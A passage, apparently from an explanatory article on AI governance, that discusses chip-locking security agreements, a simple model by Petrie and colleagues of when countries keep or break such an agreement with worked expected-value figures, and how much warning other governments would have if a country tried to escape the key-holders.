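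They also depend on governments to create demand for the technology. Some of that demand was to come from an American export rule that required tight security in some foreign data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, a month after the paper's date, that it was rescinding the rule.

In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, countries stay in the agreement if breaking it would give them at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, then breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If other countries noticed sooner and cut the chance of winning to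 50 percent, breaking it would be worth only 0.68. But a government that thought winning was three times as good as keeping the agreement would leave even with a 50 percent chance of winning.

The lock could still delay a country that wanted to escape the key-holders. A president can dismiss an official in an afternoon, but the country would have to make and install new chips without being detected. Other governments could watch its chip factories and respond before it had enough unlocked chips for a large training run. They would have much less warning if the country had kept a large stock of older, unlocked chips.
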